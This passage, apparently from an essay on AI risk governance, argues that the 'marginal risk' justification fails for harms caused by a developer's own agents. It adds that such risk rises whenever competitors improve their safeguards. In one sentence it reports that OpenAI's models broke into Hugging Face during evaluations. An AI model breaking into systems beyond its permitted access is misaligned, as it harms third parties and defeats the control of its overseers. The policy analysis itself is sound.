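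The argument from marginal risk works best for weapons advice that an attacker could get just as easily elsewhere. It doesn't work for harm that a developer's own agents cause, because a competitor's careless agents don't make the developer's own any safer. If OpenAI had cancelled its July evaluations, no other company's models would have broken into Hugging Face in place of OpenAI's.

Even where the argument works, it can stop holding without any change to the developer's model. If the careless rival fixes its safeguards, attackers no longer have an easier option, and Model M's marginal risk rises from almost nothing to one in 10,000. A developer that proceeds on this basis should therefore say publicly that it can't support the one-in-100,000 claim, and add changes in its competitors' safeguards to the list of conditions that reopen the case.
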